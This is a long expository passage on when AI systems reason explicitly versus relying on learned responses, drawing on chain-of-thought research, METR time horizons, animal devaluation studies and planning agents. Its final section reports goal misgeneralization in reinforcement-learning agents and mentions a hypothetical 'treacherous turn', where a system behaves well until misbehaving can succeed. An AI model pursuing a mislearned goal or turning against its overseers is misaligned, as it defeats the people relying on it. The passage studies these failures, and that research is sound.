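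Training a model to answer without the intermediate steps worked for several methods. One of them has the model restate a question before answering it. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the original model was right 30% of the time, while the trained model was right 98% of the time without restating the question. Training also worked for methods of ignoring irrelevant opinions in a question and judging the quality of answers. It failed for chain of thought on grade-school math problems, where direct answers didn't improve.

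Removing the written steps gradually can work better. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with a model that wrote all its steps, then removed a few tokens from the beginning of the steps at each stage of training until none were left. At each stage, the model only had to learn to do a little more internally. With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Standard training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. Mistral 7B, a much larger model, answered more than half of a set of grade-school math problems without written steps, though it still did better when it wrote them.

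The 12 layers were therefore sufficient for multiplication, but ordinary training didn't find the solution. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined such a model in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They found that it computes products of pairs of digits, stores them at earlier positions in the text and retrieves them for later digits of the answer. A model with standard training gets stuck in a solution that lacks these long-range connections. When the researchers also trained it to predict the running sum, it learned to multiply without writing out the steps.

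Multiplication is a favorable case because it belongs to TC⁰. A person multiplies one digit at a time, but the partial products don't depend on one another, so a network can compute them in parallel. But if the conjecture about the five cups is correct, no training method can fit that task into a fixed number of layers for lists of every length. Written reasoning for such a task can become shorter, as it did in Searchformer, but the model will still need it when the list is long enough.

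Whether a skill is worth internalizing also depends on how often it will be used. If a chain takes 1,000 passes and training the model to do without it takes as much compute as a billion passes, the training saves compute only after about a million questions. A company might well do that for arithmetic, but not for a problem that comes up once. The amortization gap is a further drawback, since the internalized skill may be less accurate than the chain it replaces.

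### What models do with more time

The research organization METR measures what models can do when they are free to reason and act over many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. The model works in a loop with tools, up to a limit on tokens and time.

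METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies of a model could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only given the earlier ones. METR's time horizon therefore partly measures the kind of serial work that a single forward pass can't do.

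In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. That August, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, and by May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and showed that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

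The best comparison for single passes is from December 2025, when Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied METR's method to math problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, then among the strongest models, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and this horizon was doubling about every nine months. METR had estimated the same model's horizon at roughly five hours, more than 80 times as long, on software tasks where it could use reasoning and tools. The tasks were different, and Greenblatt had a model estimate how long the problems would take humans, so the ratio only roughly indicates how much the additional steps contribute.

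A model can have a long time horizon without doing a long search. METR notes that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one attempt where a person would write it piece by piece, and they have less to look up. The time horizon measures the combined effect of better learned responses, which let a model do more in each step, and written reasoning, which lets it take more steps.

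Progress has been slower on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. More tokens are of limited help with such tasks. A model fixing a program can run the tests after each attempt and go back if they fail, but a model designing an evaluation has to rely on its own estimate of whether the design is good.

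## How agents decide when planning is worth its cost

A language model could write out its reasoning before every action, but each token takes time and computation, so an agent needs some way to decide when more thought is worthwhile. Animals face the same problem, and psychologists have long studied it by testing whether rats will keep working for food they no longer want.

### The devaluation test

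A hungry rat learns to press a lever, which drops food into a tray, and then to go to the tray and eat. The experimenters then *devalue* the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* explains that a control group goes through a similar procedure with a different food. Finally, all the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

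Pressing the lever must produce no food in this last stage, because otherwise a rat could learn by trial and error that pressing has become unpleasant. Devaluation can then reduce pressing only if the rat combines two facts it learned separately: the lever produces this food, and this food is now bad.

Drummond and Niv (2024) explain how the test separates two old theories of learning. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, so the animal stores no record of the outcome. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn which outcome an action brings. Only Tolman's theory predicts that rats will press less as soon as the food loses its value.

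Each theory describes a different stage of training. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces the results of a classic experiment in which animals trained until they had earned either 120 or 360 rewards. After 120 rewards, animals with devalued food pressed the lever less than the control group from the start of the test. After 360, devaluation made little difference at first, even though the animals no longer wanted the food. Both groups eventually stopped pressing because it produced no food.

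Long training doesn't always make behavior insensitive to devaluation. Rats that could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another still responded to devaluation after extensive training. Visits to the food tray, the last step before eating, remained sensitive too, though the evidence for this is thinner. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also notes that some animal experiments have failed to reproduce the basic effect of long training.

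Brain damage can produce either kind of behavior. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, still respond to devaluation after long training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex ignore devaluation even after moderate training. This suggests that the brain has a habit system and a planning system, and that either can take over when the other fails.

### Relying on the more certain estimate

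If both systems are available, something has to determine which one controls the next action. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses whichever system is more certain about an action's value. They modeled the habit system as model-free learning, which stores one value per action, and the planning system as a search through a learned tree of consequences. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an estimate, meaning how far it is likely to be from the truth, the value the animal uses is

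$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} Q_{\text{search}}(a) & \text{if } \sigma^2_{\text{search}}(a) < \sigma^2_{\text{habit}}(a) \\ Q_{\text{habit}}(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two variances change differently with training. The search estimate is more certain early on because search makes better use of limited experience. A new fact about the food immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it, whereas the habit system passes that information back one step at a time over many repetitions.

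Search stays inexact even after long training, because exploring a whole tree of consequences takes too much work and the brain has to approximate. Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of search adds some error. Suppose that after long training the habit's stored values have a variance of 0.015, and each step of search adds 0.01. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so search has a variance of 0.02, and the habit takes over because its variance is lower. Going to the tray is one step from the food, so search has a variance of 0.01 and keeps control. Search also keeps control when there are two actions and two foods, because the rat spreads its experience over more possibilities and the stored values stay less certain.

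The theory explains all these results with one rule, but it leaves out the time planning takes and whether a better estimate would change the agent's choice. If a rat is sure that pressing the lever is its best option, knowing exactly how much better it is than the others is useless.

### Putting a price on thinking time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, addressed both problems by treating thought as a purchase. An agent that spends time $\tau$ working out the value of an action gives up the rewards it could have earned in that time. If it earns rewards at an average rate $\bar R$, the cost is $\bar R\,\tau$. It should therefore plan when

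$$\mathrm{VPI}(a) > \bar R\,\tau.$$

VPI is the *value of perfect information*, the amount the agent can expect to gain by learning the action's true value. This information helps only if it changes the agent's choice. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the actions with the highest and second-highest habitual values. If the true value of $a$ turns out to be $q$, the gain is

$$G_a(q) = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; Q(a_2) - q\big) & \text{if } a = a_1 \\ \max\big(0,\; q - Q(a_1)\big) & \text{if } a \ne a_1,\end{cases}$$

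and $\mathrm{VPI}(a)$ is the average of $G_a(q)$ over the values that the habit system considers possible.

Suppose an agent earns 2 units of reward per second and needs half a second to evaluate an action by planning, so it gives up 1 unit of reward each time it plans. Its usual action is worth 10. It has rarely tried the alternative, which has a 25% chance of being worth 22 and is otherwise worth 4. The alternative's average value is 8.5, so the agent would normally ignore it. But planning has a 25% chance of revealing an improvement of 12, so the expected gain is 3 and the agent should plan. After more experience, the chance of 22 falls to 5% and the expected gain to 0.6, which is less than the reward the agent would give up. If the agent earned only 1 unit per second, it would give up 0.5 and should still plan.

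Keramati and colleagues simulated the devaluation test with 40 and 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated animal was still planning, and its preference for the lever disappeared as soon as the food lost its value. In the 240-trial simulation, it had stopped planning after about 100 trials, so devaluation barely changed its behavior at first. When no rewards came, the average reward rate fell, so the animal gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored values of the two actions also moved closer together. Eventually planning was worth the time again, and the animal stopped favoring the lever.

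The two theories make different predictions for an agent with two levers that deliver different foods. In Keramati and colleagues' model, the agent keeps planning if the foods are equally good, because a small correction to its estimates could change its choice. If one food is clearly better, long training should produce a habit. Daw and colleagues' rule compares only the uncertainty of the two estimates for each action, so the difference between the foods plays no such role.

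Some behavioral evidence also supports the idea that planning is the slower option. Rats in a maze often pause at a fork and look back and forth between the paths, and they do this less as they learn the maze. In one experiment, people reacted slowly while learning which response earned a reward, sped up once they knew, and slowed down again when the rule changed. The model reproduced this pattern. It also correctly predicts that unpracticed people take longer to choose when they have more options, but it predicts that the time grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas the measured increase is logarithmic.

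The formula seems to require planning in order to decide whether to plan. Keramati and colleagues avoid this by calculating VPI from the habit system's stored estimates, which is fast. But those estimates don't reflect information that only the planning system has, so an agent can fail to plan when its learned responses are out of date. When the food became poisonous after 240 trials, planning would have been very valuable, but its calculated value stayed low because the stored estimates hadn't changed. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when a person receives verbal instructions.

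### Practice and time pressure in people

Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people through long training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments in which extensive practice did not make people less sensitive to devaluation of the reward. *The evaluation of devaluation* reports a preregistered study that used money instead of food and also found no effect of longer training. The second paper suggests that many apparent habits in such experiments were artifacts of a procedure that had failed to make the reward worthless to participants.

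Limiting the time to respond gives clearer results. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarizes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four symbols. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned a new rule that swapped two of the keys. When they had to respond quickly, the group with more practice pressed the keys from the old rule more often than the other group did. When they had more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups no longer differed.

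*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found a similar pattern in people who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with the most practice favored the more familiar set when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds. Practice had therefore given people a fast response without taking away their ability to work out a better one when they had more time.

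### When planning pays

The devaluation test gives a single result after training. To measure how much someone relies on planning from one choice to the next, researchers often use the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced after the 2005 paper. In a space-themed version, a player chooses between two spaceships. The first flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the purple planet 30% of the time, and the second does the reverse. On each planet, the player picks one of two aliens, and each alien's chance of giving a reward changes slowly during the game.

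The informative case is a reward after a rare flight. Suppose the player takes the first spaceship, happens to land on the purple planet and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take the first spaceship again, because that choice ended in a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to take the second, because it usually goes to the purple planet. People's choices show both tendencies. Researchers describe the mixture by

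$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(a),$$

and estimate the weight $w$ for each person from the whole series of choices.

The task separates the two strategies well, but planning earns almost nothing in it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players with many different learning speeds and levels of randomness, and found that their rewards barely depended on $w$. They identified five reasons:

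- The chance of a reward always stays between 25% and 75%, so a good alien isn't much better than a bad one.
- These chances change so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up.
- A planner who picks the right spaceship still lands on the wrong planet 30% of the time.
- Each planet has two aliens, so even the worse planet often has a fairly good one.
- A single win or loss provides little information about an alien's value.

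Kool and colleagues then designed a task without these features. It has two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other always flies to a second planet. Each planet has one alien, which gives a changing number of points. A planner who learns that the red planet's alien is giving many points can use this when choosing from either pair, while a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately. In simulations, no single change did much to strengthen the relationship between planning and reward, but all five together made it about 230 times as strong.

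Kool and colleagues tested both versions on people recruited online and analyzed data from 381 of them. In the original task, their fitted line predicts a reward of 0.52 per trial for a player who never plans and less than half a percent more for one who always does. In the new task, the prediction rises from 0.58 to 1.25, an increase of about 115%. They report a 215% increase, but that figure is 1.25 as a percentage of 0.58. These results come from comparing different people, and those who planned more may also have been more attentive.

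Players also planned more when planning increased their reward. The median $w$ was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the new one. This could mean that people weigh the benefits of planning against its effort, but Kool and colleagues point out that something simpler, such as the possibility of losing points, may have prompted more planning. Earlier studies had found that stress, mental load and long practice reduced planning in the original task. Planning did not increase reward in that task, so players lost nothing by planning less.

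A model-free policy can match a planner on the original two-step task, even though the task seems to call for planning. Training an agent on such a task therefore gives it little incentive to learn to plan. Planning has a larger advantage over learned responses, which take little compute, when the situation changes quickly, when the agent's choices reliably have the results it predicts, and when the difference between good and bad results is large.

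### Storing predictions instead of values

An agent can also store something between a value and a full world model. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, records how often the agent can expect to visit each later state, but not how good those states are. Starting from state $s$ and taking action $a$, the expected number of later visits to state $s'$ is

$$M(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')\Big],$$

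where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 whenever the agent is in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that gives later visits less weight. If $R(s')$ is the reward in each state, the value of the action is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s').$$

The agent learns $M$ from experience, much as a model-free learner learns values. It needs only this sum to choose an action, without searching a tree.

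Suppose a rat ends up eating food after 90% of its lever presses. Ignoring the weight for time, $M$ is 0.9 for the food, so if the food is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. If the food then becomes poisonous and its value falls to −1, the value of pressing immediately becomes −0.9, and the rat stops pressing without planning when it chooses. Sensitivity to devaluation therefore shows that an animal has stored some connection between the action and its outcome, but it doesn't prove that the animal searches.

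A different test can distinguish planning from using a successor representation. Suppose the rat learns, without pressing the lever, that the tray no longer opens. A planner can combine this with what it knows about the lever and infer that pressing is now pointless. The successor representation will still contain the old 0.9 until the rat has pressed the lever several times without reaching the food. The stored predictions also depend on the agent's past behavior. If a new reward makes a different turn worthwhile halfway along a route, predictions learned on the old route will underestimate the value of setting out.

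This intermediate form reduces the computation needed for planning by storing predictions of what follows, which are slow to compute, so that the agent only has to evaluate them when it chooses. It suits an agent whose goals change more often than its surroundings.

### Learning when to imagine

Keramati and colleagues gave their simulated animal a formula for deciding when to plan. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) used reward alone to train a network to make this decision.

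The network navigates a maze on a 4×4 grid. It first has to find a hidden goal. After that, it starts from random squares and earns a reward each time it returns to the goal. An episode lasts 20 seconds, and a step takes 400 milliseconds. Instead of taking a step, the network can run a *rollout*, in which it simulates up to eight steps of its own policy and uses a learned world model to predict where they lead. It then receives the simulated steps as input, along with whether they reached the goal. A rollout takes 120 milliseconds, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 steps on average.

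After training on eight million mazes, the network used about 30% of its decisions for rollouts. It ran more of them when it was far from the goal or had just started from a new square. The network earned less when Jensen and colleagues prohibited rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but moved them to random times. It had therefore learned when a rollout was useful.

The rollouts also made the network more likely to take the first step of an imagined route that reached the goal, and less likely to take the first step of one that failed. Forcing the network to run more rollouts before it set out, up to at least 15, shortened the routes it took. This effect was much weaker when Jensen and colleagues withheld the results of the rollouts, so the improvement came mostly from the imagined routes and not from the extra computation.

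Here an amortized policy controls explicit search, because the network learns when to run a rollout and makes that decision in a single step. Jensen and colleagues built the rollout mechanism themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce one.

Ninety-four people played the same game as the network. They also thought longer when they were far from the goal or had just started from a new square. Their thinking time had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's probability of running a rollout, which is well above chance but weak. Thinking time correlated more strongly with distance to the goal, at 0.27. After accounting for distance, the correlation with rollout probability fell to 0.07.

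Recordings suggest that rats' brains may do something similar. When a rat pauses in a maze, cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, sometimes fire in the order they would if the rat were running along a path. Jensen and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of these *replays* and found that the replayed paths tended to avoid walls and pass through the goal. The rat's next move matched the start of a replay more often when the replay had reached the goal. This doesn't establish that the replay caused the move, since a rat might also replay a route it already intended to take. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that people showed more replay of possible future paths before choices where planning was more useful.

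### Language models that choose when to plan

Language models can now also learn when to plan, with planning measured in tokens rather than milliseconds. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained models to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, and must eat, sleep and fight off monsters. At every step, the model can either write a new plan before acting or just act. Each plan stays in the model's input until the model replaces it.

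They define the benefit of a new plan as the increase in expected reward compared with keeping the old one. The cost has three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

Planning uses computation, delays action, and can do harm if the agent changes plans too often. The delay doesn't matter in Crafter, because the game waits for the player. But an agent that sets out for iron, decides after two steps to look for food, and then turns back for the iron can do worse than one that sticks to either plan.

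The table gives the scores and the average number of tokens the models wrote. The larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had no training on the game. The smaller is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Some versions of it were first trained on 1,024 games played by the larger model, and some were then trained by reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | When it plans | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
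| 70B, no training on the game | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no training on the game | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no training on the game | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, examples only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, examples only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
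| 8B, examples, then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, examples, then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step took more than three times as many tokens and lost most of the benefit. In a second task, finding a path through a partly hidden graph, the model that planned at every step also doubled back the most, which is consistent with it repeatedly changing its plan. Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work, because they tended to plan either always or never.

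The fully trained small model scored slightly higher than the large model's best score while using 85% fewer tokens. It gained 0.089 points over the version that never planned, using 836 extra tokens. The large model had gained 0.036 points using about 11,000 extra tokens, so the small model's gain per extra token was roughly 30 times as large.

With reinforcement learning alone and no examples of good planning, the model that could choose when to plan wrote long plans and scored lower than the one that never planned. A model that writes bad plans gains little from learning when to write them. Training on examples that included plans helped even before reinforcement learning, compared with training on examples of the same actions without the plans.

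As judged by another language model, the best model completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. It neither completed the remaining 39% in that time nor had a good reason to drop them.

### What a charge for thinking does

The best model in the table paid nothing for its tokens, but it still planned less often and more briefly as training went on, because plans that didn't help had lowered its score. Developers can also charge for thinking directly. A *length penalty* changes the training reward to

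$$\text{reward} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \text{tokens},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a token. Unlike the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, this is a real charge, which the model can reduce by writing less.

Paglieri and colleagues trained versions of their agent with penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per token, so a 100-token plan reduced the reward by 0.1 or 0.5 points. Both penalties made the agents plan less often and more briefly, with little effect on the final score. In earlier trials, however, penalties for long answers, frequent planning and invalid actions had often led agents to stop planning completely, because an agent that hasn't yet learned to plan well is penalized before it gets any benefit from planning.

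The score would be expected to stay the same if the penalty had only removed wasted words. Paglieri and colleagues suggest instead that the agents had internalized their planning and no longer needed to write it down. The table partly supports this. If the plans had been useless, the agent that never planned should have done as well as the one that did, but it scored 0.298 against 0.387. But the penalized agents still wrote some plans, and those may have been the useful ones. The agent that never planned had also trained on examples without plans, so it may have learned less. Prohibiting plans after training could separate these explanations. If an agent had internalized its planning, its score should fall less than that of an agent trained without a penalty.

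Internalized planning would be a form of amortization and carry its usual risk on unfamiliar problems. A length penalty can hide this harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001 points. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens then subtracts 0.1 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

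| Type of question | Share of training | Correct without reasoning | Correct with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Unfamiliar | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

A model that can tell unfamiliar questions from familiar ones will reason about the unfamiliar ones, where the gain is 40 points, and answer the rest immediately. If it can't tell them apart, the average gain from reasoning is only 2.4 points, so it will learn in training to answer everything immediately. A test on the same mix of questions would then show a small loss of accuracy and far fewer tokens used, even though accuracy on unfamiliar questions had fallen from 60% to 20%. Keramati and colleagues' simulated rat failed in the same way after its food became poisonous, because nothing in its stored estimates marked the situation as new.

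A length penalty is also less flexible than the penalty on thinking in Keramati and colleagues' formula, which depends on the current reward rate and so changes with circumstances. The length penalty is fixed during training, so a model that has learned to answer briefly because most questions are unimportant may do the same when a mistake would be serious. Some developers offer a reasoning-effort setting that lets the user request more thought on a particular question. With adaptive effort, the model decides how much to reason, so the user doesn't have to, but this again relies on a learned judgment. Xu and colleagues' method for skipping unneeded reasoning uses a separate probe to make that judgment.

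People can also read and replace written plans, a benefit that token counts don't measure. When a person wrote the plans, Paglieri and colleagues' fully trained agent finished the game by mining a diamond, which it never did alone. An agent that had moved all its planning into its parameters might score just as well by itself, but it would have no written plan for a person to correct.

Paglieri and colleagues did not test their penalized agents on changed rules, but the devaluation experiment suggests a way to do it. After training, researchers would change a recipe in the game, so that a pickaxe requires a different material, and state the change in the prompt. An agent that still plans from its knowledge of recipes should collect the new material, while one that has only learned the sequence of actions will keep collecting the old one. If the agent fails, researchers could remove the limit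 on its writing and test it again. Practiced people overcame their old key presses when they had more than 600 milliseconds. An agent that similarly recovered when allowed to write more would have kept the ability to plan and learned only to use it less.

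## Whether a policy that does not search still pursues outcomes

An agent that has only learned a sequence of actions behaves just like one that plans until the task requires different actions. A policy distilled from search can act as if it pursued a goal in the situations its training covers, so a system that does not search may still bring about particular outcomes very reliably. Whether a system searches depends on its internal computation, but we can tell whether it pursues an outcome only when the goal, the rules or the situation changes.

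### Steering without search

The alignment researcher Abram Demski divides optimization into *selection* and *control* in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try many options and compare them before settling on one, while a control process gets only one path through the world and has to correct its course as it goes. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a plant, which reaches complicated results without representing them anywhere. A guided missile may use a simple world model to track its target, but Demski expects it calculates its course by formula. If so, it pursues an outcome without searching.

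The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer covers only selection, so it leaves out all three. Demski thinks a controller could still be severely misaligned, though not through an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can succeed by behaving badly. He notes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in chess programs.

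In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett gives an example of how a policy could generalize badly without search. Suppose a developer trains a lunar lander in a simulator where the landing pad is always red, even though a pair of flags, not the color, marks a pad. The lander could learn three rules for setting the power of its two thrusters, one each for red ground to the left, to the right and directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will fly competently into the crater without comparing outcomes.

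Evan Hubinger objected that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization. Barnett answered that the policy's rules could call on complicated subroutines, including searches, such as one for the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger regarded such a system as an ordinary optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. Barnett replied that an objective full of special cases explains no more than a list of the rules would.

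Hubinger is right about the lander, whose rules would fail if a cliff stood between it and the red ground. But Barnett's point about where to look for the fault still holds. If the rules start the wrong search, the fault is in the rules, and inspecting the route-finder won't reveal it.

### Staying close to past behavior

Millidge argues that amortized systems are probably much safer than direct optimizers. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before, so developers can rely only on its objective being right. What an amortized system can do in a new situation is limited by how well its network generalizes, and Millidge doubts that neural networks can generalize accurately far from their training data. He therefore expects its behavior to stay close to what it learned.

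With more computation, an amortized system fits its training distribution more closely. If that distribution gives little probability to dangerous actions, a better fit should make the system safer. Its abilities should also improve gradually and predictably. Developers could shape the system through its training data as well as its reward. The main remaining risk would be that the system generalizes wrongly.

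This argument is strongest for systems that imitate a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning creates new examples as the policy improves, and the Generals.io program learned to beat the best human players that way without imitating search. Its behavior may stay close to its own past behavior, but that past behavior was not human. A more basic difficulty is that staying close to past behavior is safe only if that behavior still suits the new situation. Barnett's lander was doing exactly what it did in training when it flew toward red ground.

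### Skill without the intended goal

Reinforcement learning agents have failed in the way Barnett described. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained feedforward networks on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

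This is called *goal misgeneralization*, where the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. It happened in other games too.

- In mazes where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent went to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
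- An agent rewarded for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the cause of goal misgeneralization with two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute, such as "go right", require different behavior. The second, $\beta$, is the share of such levels after deployment. The risk of learning the substitute is greatest when $\alpha$ is near 0, because training then barely distinguishes the goals, and the harm is greatest when $\beta$ is near 1.

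A small increase in $\alpha$ can be enough. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agent by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training also worked, even when the coin could appear anywhere in testing. The maze agent needed more variety, and relied on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training.

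Learning more about the world would not necessarily correct an agent's wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that any agent capable across enough variations of an environment must have learned how causes and effects work in that environment. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given, and an agent with an accurate world model can still have learned the wrong goal if the training environment was ambiguous.

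One of the CoinRun experiments also gives evidence about whether the agent searched. The agent had two learned outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates value. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An agent that searched for positions its critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall, but this one went through in all 114 cases. This is good evidence that it wasn't searching with the critic's values, though it could have computed something else internally. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization doesn't require it.

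Their formal definition accordingly uses only behavior. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

A policy that does no search can still pass a test for pursuing a goal. The test compares two explanations of a path, one in which it came from an agent pursuing some reward and one in which it came from a "device", a fixed policy with no particular goal. Each possible reward or device is weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. If the agent explanation is more probable but the agent earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, and a path that got stuck had a probability of about 7%.

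### A maze network with an adjustable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these maze agents, a network with 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese was always within the top right 5×5 squares. They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

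Whether the policy went to the cheese depended on the maze. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Someone planning a route would care about the steps, since cheese behind a wall may be close but slow to reach. The pull toward the cheese therefore looks more like a response to seeing it nearby than the result of planning a route.

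The network nevertheless stores a target location that researchers can change. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

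This control was only partial. The edits worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows. A network can evidently contain something that works like a goal and can be redirected without retraining, even though nobody has shown that the network compares routes.

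### Chess in unfamiliar conditions

Chess allows a more direct comparison with search. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench data to output Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or had two bishops on the same color of square. They then tested the model on these kinds of positions and on others it could not have seen.

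| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model's knowledge of the rules generalized much better than its ability to choose good moves. Its low score on shuffled starting positions is misleading, because an opening position has many good moves, and the model chose one of Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. In positions with extra pieces, it did so only 43.1% of the time, which is a real loss of skill.

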